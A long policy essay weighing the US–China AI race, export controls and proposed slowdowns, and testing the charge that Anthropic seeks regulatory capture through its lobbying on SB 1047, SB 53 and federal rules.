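"Staying ahead" covers three policies. A country can slow its rival, speed itself up, or agree on limits with its rival. These policies leave different amounts of time for safety work. Suppose, for example, that American companies working at full speed would reach some dangerous level of capability in 24 months and Chinese companies in 30.

| Policy | US arrives (month) | China arrives (month) | Lead (months) |
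|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| Controls slow China by 12 months | 24 | 42 | 18 |
| The US speeds itself up by 6 months | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| The same, but China copies half the gain | 18 | 27 | 9 |
| Both agree to take 12 months longer | 36 | 42 | 6 |

If the US insists on arriving first, the US deadline is the date China would arrive. Controls move that deadline from month 30 to month 42. Speeding up doubles the US lead, but only by having the US reach the danger sooner. The deadline stays at month 30, or moves earlier if China copies some of the progress.

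One good argument for speeding up anyway is that safety research may need capable models. Amodei compares studying safety on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, twelve months with nearly dangerous models may be more useful than a longer wait with weak ones. But this only works if the leader actually stops before its models become dangerous, when a very valuable product is almost finished.

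Anthropic supports slowing China's AI development and speeding up America's. Chhabra told ChinaTalk, in *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, that the company works on power supplies and permits so that the US can build more AI infrastructure, and stresses export controls because hardware is America's advantage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the same pairing in US policy since 2022. The two policies work well together as a plan for winning, but they fit less well with caution. In the optimistic scenario of Anthropic's May paper, the US is 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 "and the lead is growing." If the US were using its lead to slow down, the lead should shrink, unless the controls were slowing China even more. The paper mentions "breathing room" for setting rules and norms, but nowhere describes American companies holding back. Amodei's September essay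 does, though he also promises that the US can keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown.

Speeding up AI development conflicts with agreeing to limits as soon as those limits constrain development. A government can build first to bargain later, but its rival has to believe that it will bargain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms raced to disaster when each believed the other would never stop. A country that announces it will win no matter what is telling its rival that it will never stop either.

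### Bargaining from in front

The two aims Amodei most needs to reconcile are slowing China and reaching an agreement with it. Beijing's first response was discouraging. Two days after the September essay, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked NPR, in WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026): if the US wants China's help on safety while restricting its computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

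Supporters of the entente answer that a lead provides both time and bargaining power. A government that is falling behind may prefer a deal to certain defeat, but it has little reason to accept limits if it expects to win. Anthropic argued in May that talks are most likely to succeed when the US has a large advantage. If the talks fail, the democracies still have the extra months their lead gave them. The argument about time is stronger than the one about bargaining power because it doesn't require any goodwill from Beijing.

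The record of nuclear diplomacy offers little support for the first half. Amodei's model for a speed limit on self-improvement is SALT, the American–Soviet talks that produced an agreement capping missile numbers in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. In 1946, when only the US had the bomb, Moscow rejected the American plan for international control, and it tested its own bomb three years later. Two cases don't settle the matter, but they suggest that a country may respond to a rival's lead by working harder to catch up.

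The legal scholar Peter Salib thinks China can be persuaded to negotiate, but on different terms. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that Beijing will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten to throttle China's AI to get a mutual one. A threat works as leverage if the other side can end it by agreeing. But in January Amodei likened selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, which makes it hard to justify lifting the chip controls in exchange for a deal. If the controls are permanent, they can gain time, but the US will have to offer something else, most obviously to slow its own AI development.

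Another obstacle is that China may not see the danger. The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Max Tegmark co-founded. The model has two players and four inputs: the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting once it fears a catastrophe more, regardless of its chip supply.

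The China researcher Kyle Chan writes in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that Chinese companies have little computing power and progress more slowly, so they believe runaway self-improvement is a long way off, and that policymakers seem to agree. Controls may therefore give the US more time while making China less interested in a slowdown. But China can't advance very fast without chips, whatever its companies and policymakers believe.

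Even two willing governments would have trouble checking on each other. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, which they couldn't. Training runs are more like the underground tests because they are easy to hide.

### The case against the entente

Tegmark's attack is the most complete. *The AGI Entente Delusion* argues that the strategy is against America's own security interests, whatever one's ethics or geopolitics. Tegmark thinks the first country to build superintelligence loses along with everyone else, because nobody yet knows how to control it, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He would have the US and China each restrict such systems at home out of self-interest, as they do with other dangerous products, while competing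 freely over AI tools that people can control. This requires no treaty or trust at the start.

As with a single company, whether he is right depends on how much safer a careful leader is than a careless one. Amodei and Tegmark disagree mainly about that, and calling either man inconsistent doesn't help to settle it. Tegmark's alternative also has a gap, because self-interest will restrain Beijing only if Beijing is afraid. Chan's report suggests that it mostly isn't, or that it fears other things.

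A weaker objection requires no view about superintelligence. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks what the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. Amodei could reply that AI that improves itself would soon overwhelm those other factors. Bauschard answers that AI that powerful might also overwhelm American control. Neither man can assume such powerful AI and consider only the consequences that suit his argument, and Amodei at least admits the danger to American control.

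Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, disputes the description of China in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argues that there is little evidence of a Chinese state project to reach superintelligence first, that Beijing has cared more about spreading useful AI through its economy, and that American talk of a race encourages such a race. Chan's account supports much of this, but Chan also says that Chinese companies are working on self-improvement and trying to close the gap, and Anthropic points to tens of billions of dollars Beijing has put into AI and chips. China can be trying hard to catch up without planning to take over the world with superintelligence. Export controls might be a sensible response to the effort to catch up, but a crash programme makes sense only if China has such a plan.

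Mowshowitz agrees completely with Amodei about not selling chips, but doesn't believe "an aggressively adversarial framing" leads to good outcomes. He also notes that the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others is presumably the United States. A freelance policy adviser made a related point about the framing in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter to The Straits Times, citing a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat.

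This is the fairest criticism of Amodei on this subject, because he could accept it and give up very little. He could defend the controls by saying that nobody should build this technology in a hurry, which applies to Washington too. That argument might not help much in Beijing, where the Global Times objected to the "containment provisions" themselves, but it might matter to American voters and legislators, who would have to support any agreement.

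### Do the controls widen the gap?

The answer depends on which gap one measures. The gap in computing power seems large and growing. According to an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans that Anthropic cites, Huawei's chips would provide 4 percent as much total processing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Another study Anthropic cites estimates that if the US tightened the restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Executives at leading Chinese labs also say the shortage of chips is one of their main constraints.

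The quality gap between American and Chinese models has apparently shrunk. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that it fell from 12–14 months to 2–3 months while the US kept tightening its controls. Anthropic said in May that American models were at least several months ahead, though it called such estimates uncertain. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby has concluded that the controls failed, according to The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026).

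A rough calculation shows how the two gaps relate. Suppose both sides know the same methods, and effective computing power (chips multiplied by improvements in how well people use them) grows by a factor of *g* each year. A country with one eleventh of the chips is then log 11 / log *g* years behind. That is about 21 months if *g* is 4, 12 months if *g* is 10, and 6 months if *g* is 100. So the faster AI advances, the shorter the lead that a given advantage in chips provides. This is a problem for the entente, since Amodei's reason for slowing down is that progress has sped up, though a lot more can happen in each month of that lead.

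A gap of two or three months is smaller than most of these figures, so chip counts probably leave out something that helps Chinese labs. Anthropic attributes the small gap to evasion. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia, which was possible because the law covered chip sales but not remote use. Some labs also open thousands of fake accounts to collect American models' answers and train on them, a practice called distillation. Skill is another possible explanation, and Anthropic itself calls the talent in Chinese labs world-class.

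No result seems likely to change anyone's mind about the controls. Supporters can credit the controls if the gap grows and blame the loopholes if it shrinks. Critics can point to the shrinking gap, but it might have shrunk faster, or vanished, without controls.

A better test is what happens to Chinese models when one of the loopholes closes. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close the one for remote access, but by May, according to Anthropic, the Senate had not passed the bill. Losing American chips might hurt Chinese developers a good deal. An executive at one large Chinese cloud company called the effect of getting them "huge, really huge", though a company that wants more chips has a reason to exaggerate. If Chinese releases keep their pace after remote access is cut off and the rules are strictly enforced, supporters of the controls will have lost their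 best excuse. If releases slow sharply, Mallaby's verdict will look premature.

### "Whoever wins AI wins"

The argument that America must beat China is also the most popular argument against regulating AI in America, and Altman has used it too. Within three days of Amodei's September essay, President Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, The New Indian Express reported. He described calls for his administration to slow AI down as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the US. He also said the US was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*.

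Trump and Amodei both think a Chinese lead would be terrible. Amodei concludes that the US should deny China chips and use some of the time it gains to slow down, while Trump refuses to slow down at all. This is a serious practical problem for the entente, even if its reasoning is sound. Anthropic had warned that governments might avoid rules in a close race, but Trump avoided them while saying the US was ahead. A president who thinks everything depends on winning will always have a reason to want a bigger lead, so people who describe the contest that way shouldn't be surprised when he won't slow down.

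His own record fits the slogan badly. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200 chips, which were far better than anything it could legally sell in China at the time. There may be commercial or diplomatic reasons for that decision, but someone who believes that whoever wins AI wins would want a very good reason to let China buy better chips.

The China argument also justifies much less than its users want. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the rules safety advocates ask for would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. Taking 2 percent off a tenfold advantage leaves 9.8. That loss is too small to decide the race, so fear of China is a bad reason to oppose audits or safety testing. It is a much better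 reason to oppose a long slowdown by the US alone. If the lead is only three months, a one-year pause would last four times as long as the lead, and Amodei himself concedes that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down without China.

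## Asking who gains from the rules they want

Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. They almost never have, but they have quite often sought regulation that would hurt their competitors. Sacks suspects Anthropic of doing this, and the signers of the MisAnthropic Statement made a related complaint about "self-serving regulation." This charge is easier to check than one about private feelings, because anyone can read the rules. The first thing to check is who would pay for them.

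### Bootleggers and Baptists

The modern theory of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes his 1971 conclusion that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." Stigler thought that industries buy regulation with votes and money, much as they buy anything else. Control over who may enter the market is one of the most valuable things a government can offer them. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new trunk airline start up since the board's creation in 1938. Passengers paid for this, but each lost too little to organise against it, while a few airlines gained enough to make lobbying worthwhile.

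In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained how such rules win public support. Baptists campaign for a ban on Sunday liquor sales because they think drinking on Sunday is wrong. Bootleggers like the ban because it closes the legal shops for a day. The Baptists give a respectable reason for the law and the bootleggers quietly support it, and the two groups never have to meet. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the idea to AI, arguing that "Baptist" groups teach lawmakers who know little about a new technology to think mainly about its harms, and that industry lobbyists can then bend the resulting rules. Amodei's critics say he plays both roles.

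Economists call the bootleggers' trick "raising rivals' costs." A firm can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. So when an AI company says that a rule it supports would hurt it too, that is a weaker defence against the charge of self-interest than it sounds.

A critic who accuses a firm of regulatory capture has to show three things: that the firm influenced the rule, that the rule departs from the public interest, and that the firm benefits. The first two come from Wei, Ezell and colleagues, who define capture in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. The third adds the motive that Stigler had in mind. A firm's support for a rule shows none of these, since legislators may have ignored the firm, the rule may be a good one, and the firm may lose money by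 it.

The public interest is the hardest of the three to establish. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, they got 14 goals. Capture can produce a rule that is too weak as easily as one that is too strict, so an accuser needs to say which they mean. Otherwise they can treat support for a strict rule as an attempt to crush rivals and support for a lax rule as an attempt to escape control, and nothing the company could support would count in its favour.

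### A $5 million rule

Suppose a law costs every AI developer it covers $5 million a year (an invented figure), mostly for staff to write and publish safety reports.

| Firm | Yearly revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost if firms below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $20 million | 25% of revenue | Nothing |
| Mid-sized rival | $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| Market leader | $4.6 billion | About 0.1% | About 0.1% |

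Without an exemption, the law favors the leader, because a cost that might put the start-up out of business barely affects the leader. With the exemption, the start-up has an advantage over both larger firms, and the mid-sized firm is hurt most. If both larger firms keep 10% of their revenue as profit, the law costs the mid-sized firm a tenth of its profit and the leader about a hundredth.

The threshold also penalises growth. A firm that grows from $499 million to $501 million takes on the whole $5 million at once, and at a 10% margin it needs another $50 million in sales to earn that back. A firm just below the threshold might hold off growing or sell itself to the leader. Legislators could fix this by phasing the duties in.

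An exemption for small firms answers the charge that a rule protects giants from start-ups, but not the charge that it protects them from the next-largest firms. Still, 1% of revenue is a small barrier. One economist told Wei and colleagues that regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs." Five million dollars is 0.5% of the cost of such a run. The price of computing power does far more than paperwork to keep newcomers away from the frontier.

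Regulation can affect open-weight developers, who publish their trained models for anyone to download and run, differently from other firms. A revenue threshold exempts a developer that gives its models away and earns little, while a threshold based on training costs might cover that same developer even if it has no revenue. The kind of duty matters more to these developers than the cost of complying. They can publish a safety plan as easily as anyone else, but they can't monitor their users or withdraw a dangerous model once thousands of people have copies. A law requiring either could therefore eliminate open-weight competitors, even if most other firms could comply at little cost.

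Licensing is also much more dangerous to competition than disclosure, because a firm has to wait for permission instead of just publishing a report and carrying on. If approval takes six months and a start-up spends $10 million a month on staff and computing, it spends $60 million before its first sale, which is twelve times the yearly cost of the reports. The market leader has to wait to release its new model too, but its old ones bring in over $380 million a month while it waits. Licensing is the control over entry that Stigler described, and it deserves more suspicion than a duty to publish.

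A company of any size can also gain from a law that requires what it already does. A former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that large companies may want such laws so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. If the leader already spends $4.5 million of the $5 million voluntarily, the law costs it only half a million more, while a careless rival of the same size pays the full amount. Exempting start-ups would not remove this advantage. But a law meant simply to make careless companies behave like careful ones would have the same effect.

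### What researchers have found

Most research on capture in AI policy focuses on the risk of rules that are too weak. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts from government, universities and civil society, excluding anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. A majority feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, and only three mentioned that companies might use regulation against competitors. The channel of influence they mentioned most, in 15 interviews, was agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions politicians discuss. Most didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy.

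These are the opinions of a small group, and one of them is out of date. An expert said that AI developers were not yet aiming to build barriers because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully. By August 2026 Anthropic was reportedly earning at a rate of $65 billion a year, so it has much more to protect than it did in 2024.

The policy analyst Dean Ball, who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, has observed that technology firms have rarely lobbied for barriers of this sort. This helps the company more, because it makes Sacks's theory less likely at the outset. But it can't rule out an exception, and few earlier technology firms told governments that their product might kill everyone. Ball is himself skeptical of a central AI regulator. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI developers aren't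 the only ones who might capture it. AI also threatens the incomes of lawyers, teachers, media companies and the healthcare industry, and they could use a regulator to protect themselves.

According to the Longterm Wiki, a 2025 paper by Metcalf in *AI & Society* argues that AI safety regulation is especially vulnerable to capture because powerful incumbents can exploit it for economic or political advantage. This argument is a reason to examine safety rules carefully, but it doesn't show that any particular company has captured one.

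Safety language can also help companies avoid regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how AI developers, in their voluntary safety policies, present their tests for dangerous capabilities as rigorous enough to show when a model needs stronger safeguards. When a legislature proposes binding rules, they call the same science "nascent." OpenAI used the word in 2023, and in 2024 Anthropic said of California's SB 1047 that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." Yew and Judge compare the voluntary rules, which cover what binding ones would have covered, to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that a wildfire has nothing left to burn there.

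Their analysis is conceptual. They don't measure an effect on any law or claim that the safety work is useless. The two descriptions can both be true, because a test may be good enough for a company to act on and still too crude to write into a statute. It would be suspicious if a company kept calling its science too young for law year after year while relying on it to reassure the public.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to evading existing laws, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that it is against the national interest. Sacks makes roughly the same arguments against regulating AI. Counting instances in news stories can't show how much capture there is, as Birhane and colleagues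 acknowledge. But the results suggest that companies seeking favours from governments talk about freedom to innovate at least as readily as about danger.

The newest study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), tests whether companies influence officials by overwhelming them with technical evidence. It found little sign of this in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Businesses also weren't unusually likely to cite their own work.

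Tran and colleagues find little sign of capture through public comments alone. But they didn't measure whether the comments changed any rule, and a company with good access to officials may not need to submit a well-sourced comment. They also cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's caution that a rule matching what a group wanted doesn't prove the group captured the regulator, and that caution applies to this whole dispute.

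### From Andreessen to Sacks

Others made the accusation well before Sacks did. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used Yandle's term "bootleggers" for AI executives who wanted the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. That October the computer scientist Andrew Ng said that large companies were stoking fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open source. LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of attempting regulatory capture. Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which hardly fits a conspiracy by big technology companies.

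Hinton's reply doesn't answer the claim that the industry exploits a fear it didn't invent. Yandle's Baptists sincerely support banning Sunday alcohol sales, and their sincerity makes them very useful to the bootleggers, who profit from the ban.

The accusers also had money at stake. Andreessen's firm owns a large portfolio of AI companies, as Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* pointed out. Meta was giving its models away and had a lot to lose from limits on open weights. Ng ran a fund that builds AI start-ups. Wei and colleagues list Andreessen and LeCun among those whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests. Andreessen Horowitz has since joined Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in a political fund that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies the industry likes, according to Birhane and colleagues.

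The accusers could still be right. But if a financial stake is enough to discredit Amodei's support for regulation, it also discredits Andreessen's opposition. The same test applies to Anthropic's defenders. Fortune (2025) reported that Reid Hoffman called the company "one of the good guys" in October 2025 and said in the same exchange that his venture firm had invested in it.

That month, Amodei (2025) answered Sacks in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* with two arguments that bear on capture. First, SB 53, the California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei said that Anthropic had supported this exemption and proposed an early version of it. Second, he said that damaging start-ups "makes no sense for us" because Anthropic works with tens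 of thousands of them and they are among its most important customers.

Sacks's charge is weak as a theory about SB 53 and start-ups. The first argument against it is the better one. A company that wanted to burden start-ups with paperwork would be foolish to propose exempting them, and SB 53 is a disclosure law, so nobody has to wait for a licence. The second argument covers only some start-ups. Anthropic could want its customers to succeed, such as a company that builds a legal research tool on Claude, and still want start-ups that train competing models to fail. But the exemption protects both kinds of start-up until they grow past the threshold.

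The law may still have suited Anthropic in other ways. According to The Decoder, Clark argued on X at the time for simple rules, partly to avoid the kind of "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach" that he thought nuclear power had ended up with. A company might well want a light law now to prevent a heavy one after an accident. This kind of self-interest differs from the kind Sacks alleged and is closer to what the signers of the MisAnthropic Statement suspect.

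Anthropic's treatment in 2026 suggests that it had not captured the federal government. Fortune (2026) reported that, during a dispute with the Pentagon, the Trump administration labelled the company a "supply chain risk", Trump called its people "leftwing nut jobs", and the defence secretary called Amodei "an ideological lunatic". In June the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to the company's Fable 5 model. A company can still try hard to capture a government and fail, and it may have more success in Sacramento or in Congress. But attempted capture is a lesser charge, and it requires evidence of what the company was trying to get.

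### A "DMV for AI"

The quarrel resumed in August 2026. On the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker repeated a remark that people he trusted had attributed to Amodei, that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point." Sacks called the idea hubristic and repeated his charge of regulatory capture. Anthropic's communications chief called Baker's story "complete and utter nonsense." Sacks noted that Amodei himself hadn't directly denied it (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). A secondhand remark that the company denies is poor evidence, and even if Amodei did say it, it would be evidence about his ambitions, not about any rule.

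In a long reply on X, Amodei rejected what he called a "false choice" between letting regulation concentrate AI in a few hands and distributing it widely. He wrote that courts can feel stuffy and elitist but protect weak people better than mob justice does, and that good institutions can spread power in the same way. He thought AI tends to concentrate power anyway, because better models need more computing power, and that open weights only partly help, because whoever has the most chips can make the most use of the weights.

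Amodei's main claim was that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies down while "*advantaging* smaller competitors." His examples were federal tests that are stricter for frontier models than for weaker ones, and the exemptions in the California bills. He added that his preferred way of pacing AI would limit only the very best models and leave everyone behind them free to catch up, which "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs."

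This is a good answer for a company well behind the frontier, but a weaker one for a company about to reach it. In the same post, Amodei supported testing open-weight models "when they get closer to the frontier", which is when they start to threaten Anthropic's sales. The timing has an obvious safety reason, since models become dangerous as they become capable. But a rule that gets stricter as a challenger approaches the frontier makes it harder to overtake the leaders, even if it may help the challenger catch up with them. If every leading company had to slow down, each could also spend less on racing the others, and the savings would offset some of their lost sales.

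Sacks objected that the kind of agency Amodei wanted would be "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers and are famous for their queues. He argued that models would wait for approval while Chinese companies went ahead. This objection has some force against licensing, as the six-month example showed, but very little against a law like SB 53. Its force against Amodei therefore depends on how far his proposals have moved towards licensing. In October 2025 he was defending a duty to publish. By August 2026 he was supporting tests before release, which can turn into a licence if a model that fails them can't be sold.

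Kahn, who edits AI coverage at Fortune, thought Sacks's comparison helped Amodei, because most people are glad that drivers need licenses. San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them, though Kahn conceded that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow than small restaurants do. The restaurant example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs far less than entering frontier AI. Diners would still have plenty of choice if rules drove out one restaurant in twenty, but losing even one company from a market with five or six serious competitors would noticeably reduce competition.

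The two men's underlying disagreement is about what the public needs, and either could hold his view without a financial stake in AI. Sacks wrote that he and his allies think frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize", while Amodei thinks it is too dangerous to release untested.

The proposal most open to capture attracted less attention. Amodei said he supported Hassabis's idea for a body like FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the federal government's AI testing centre, told the Associated Press in *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) that the companies were promising to set their own terms for audits and choose who would examine them, not asking for more oversight from the centre. Stosz now works for an organisation that tests models, so he has a stake in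 the outcome. But his worry has a precedent in the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash, which Yew and Judge compare with AI evaluators. Those agencies had an incentive to give good ratings to the banks that paid them.

### Warnings as a sales pitch

AI safety figures can also be accused of gaining from their warnings even if no law follows. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* calls Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, "a pitch deck too." Calling AI the most consequential technology in history warns the public but also excites investors, and calling Anthropic the responsible company is both a moral claim and an advertisement. Seventeen days after the essay appeared, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

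The point about the double message is fair, but the timing proves little. Companies don't usually arrange $30 billion in seventeen days, so the talks had probably begun before investors read the essay. Anthropic has also raised money so often that almost anything Amodei publishes will come out shortly before a funding round. A better test would be whether investors pay more for companies that warn about AI than for equally successful companies that don't. The New Republic offers no such comparison, and it concludes that the situation is "more structurally tragic" than hypocritical, because anyone who stopped would lose out to competitors.

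Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the leading companies can attract investors and win deals for computing power with suppliers such as Nvidia and Google by presenting themselves as the safest bet. Smaller competitors then find both harder to get, which Rolfes called "a wall or a moat." The leading companies would benefit from talking about safety, but the benefit would come from customers and suppliers rather than the state, so it isn't regulatory capture, nor is it objectionable if the company really is safer.

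Baker's complaint on the podcast was nearly the opposite. He thought Amodei's warnings had hurt business by turning the public against AI and encouraging opposition to data centres. Both accusations can be right, since a warning might impress investors and also frighten voters. But someone who makes both has to show that the gain outweighs the loss, and neither Baker nor Sacks tried to.

Amodei's statements about jobs don't settle the question either. Ma (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that he once predicted AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs and later described it as multiplying what workers can do. Ma adds that Altman changed his message in a similar way as both men's companies headed for the stock market. If gloomy predictions helped sell shares, both men had a reason to keep making them then. A cynic could answer that Amodei says whatever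 suits his audience, but he may also just have changed his mind.

Amodei argues in his defence that people distrust technology companies whatever they say, so advertising can't fix the problem. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote. Until then, he thinks a company loses no more credibility by being honest about risk than by staying silent, and may gain some. This is an admission that candour can benefit a company, but the warnings could still be true.

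Some people who share Amodei's fears make a sharper complaint. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will for action. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the focus on existential risk pushes aside harms that already exist, such as the use of AI in war. Both describe agenda-setting, the channel that came up most often in Wei and colleagues' interviews. On this view, the companies profit from fear by presenting themselves as the people who will handle it, and they hope to avoid a stricter law.

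### When a selfish rule is a good rule

Suppose a restaurant spends $20,000 a year keeping its kitchen clean, while the place next door doesn't bother and charges less. The owner of the clean restaurant campaigns for compulsory inspections. She would profit from them, because her neighbour would have to start cleaning too. She is both a bootlegger, who gains from the rule, and a Baptist, who supports it for the public good. Her customers should still want the law, because inspections would also stop people from getting food poisoning.

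Anthropic's best argument is that if it already takes precautions its competitors skip, almost any sensible safety law will help it compete with them. Treating that advantage as proof of bad faith would mean that a careful company could honestly support almost no sensible safety law. The critics' best argument is that even a careful company shouldn't write the safety rules for its own industry, because it may sincerely come to believe that safety requires its own methods.

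So it helps to look for another rule that would protect the public just as well but benefit the company less, and see how the company reacts to it. In the invented example, phasing in the $5 million cost would help mid-sized firms without making anyone less safe. A leader that only wanted safety would have little reason to object, while one that wanted the barrier would oppose the change. The test can mislead, because a company might oppose an amendment for honest technical reasons or endorse one that it knows will never pass. For Anthropic, the most revealing amendment would let the government choose the company's examiners and publish whatever they found.

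## Comparing public statements with lobbying

Companies often propose changes to AI bills, and some of their letters are public. Anyone who suspects Anthropic of telling the public one thing and legislators another can therefore compare a dated public position with what the company sent lawmakers around that time, looking at each requested change separately. A change may weaken a duty, shift its cost to rivals, fix a real defect in the bill, or do more than one of these.

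The dates matter because Anthropic's position has changed a good deal. In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate committee that the law should require tests and audits during training, and that models should have to pass them before release. By 2025 the company was asking only for transparency. In June 2026 it again wanted mandatory testing, and it wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains the middle period by saying that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so early laws might have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. That argument is reasonable, but it seems hard to square with his testimony, since he asked for mandatory testing in the middle of 2023.

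### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, and would have let the state sue them for careless practices before anyone was hurt.

That July, Anthropic sent legislators a letter offering to support the bill if they amended it. It wanted them to focus on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" and to let the attorney general sue only once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. It also opposed a new state agency for frontier models and asked legislators to remove the whistleblower protections. It argued that AI safety had no established best practices, and that an agency with no experience of building frontier models might demand the wrong things and harm start-ups. The lack of established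 best practices is a real difficulty, but the worry about start-ups is much weaker, since few of them spend $100 million training a model.

These changes would have weakened the duties of every large developer. Another request would have spared cloud companies from having to check who was renting large amounts of computing power. Anthropic doesn't run a cloud business, but Amazon, one of its main investors, does, so this request looks more like a favour than the others do. None of the requests would have put a competing developer at a disadvantage, so the letter is poor evidence for Sacks's theory that Anthropic wants rules to crush its rivals. It is much better evidence that Anthropic wanted less regulation than Amodei had asked the Senate for a year earlier.

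A company may also ask for amendments because it wants a bill to survive. SB 1047 had powerful opponents, and a weaker version with some industry support might have had a better chance. One way to check for this motive is to look at what the company does after its requests are granted. Legislators granted all or part of nearly every request Anthropic made, and under the amended bill the state could no longer seek penalties for carelessness alone. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that he wasn't certain, and he didn't formally endorse it. That was lukewarm for a company that had got most of what it asked for. But OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, and Elon Musk of xAI was the only head of a frontier developer who clearly supported it. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

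### Three fights in 2025

Anthropic's lobbying matched its public statements better the next year. In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Amodei opposed it in a *New York Times* essay on 5 June and asked for federal transparency rules instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. OpenAI and Google had already asked the White House for federal rules that would override state ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

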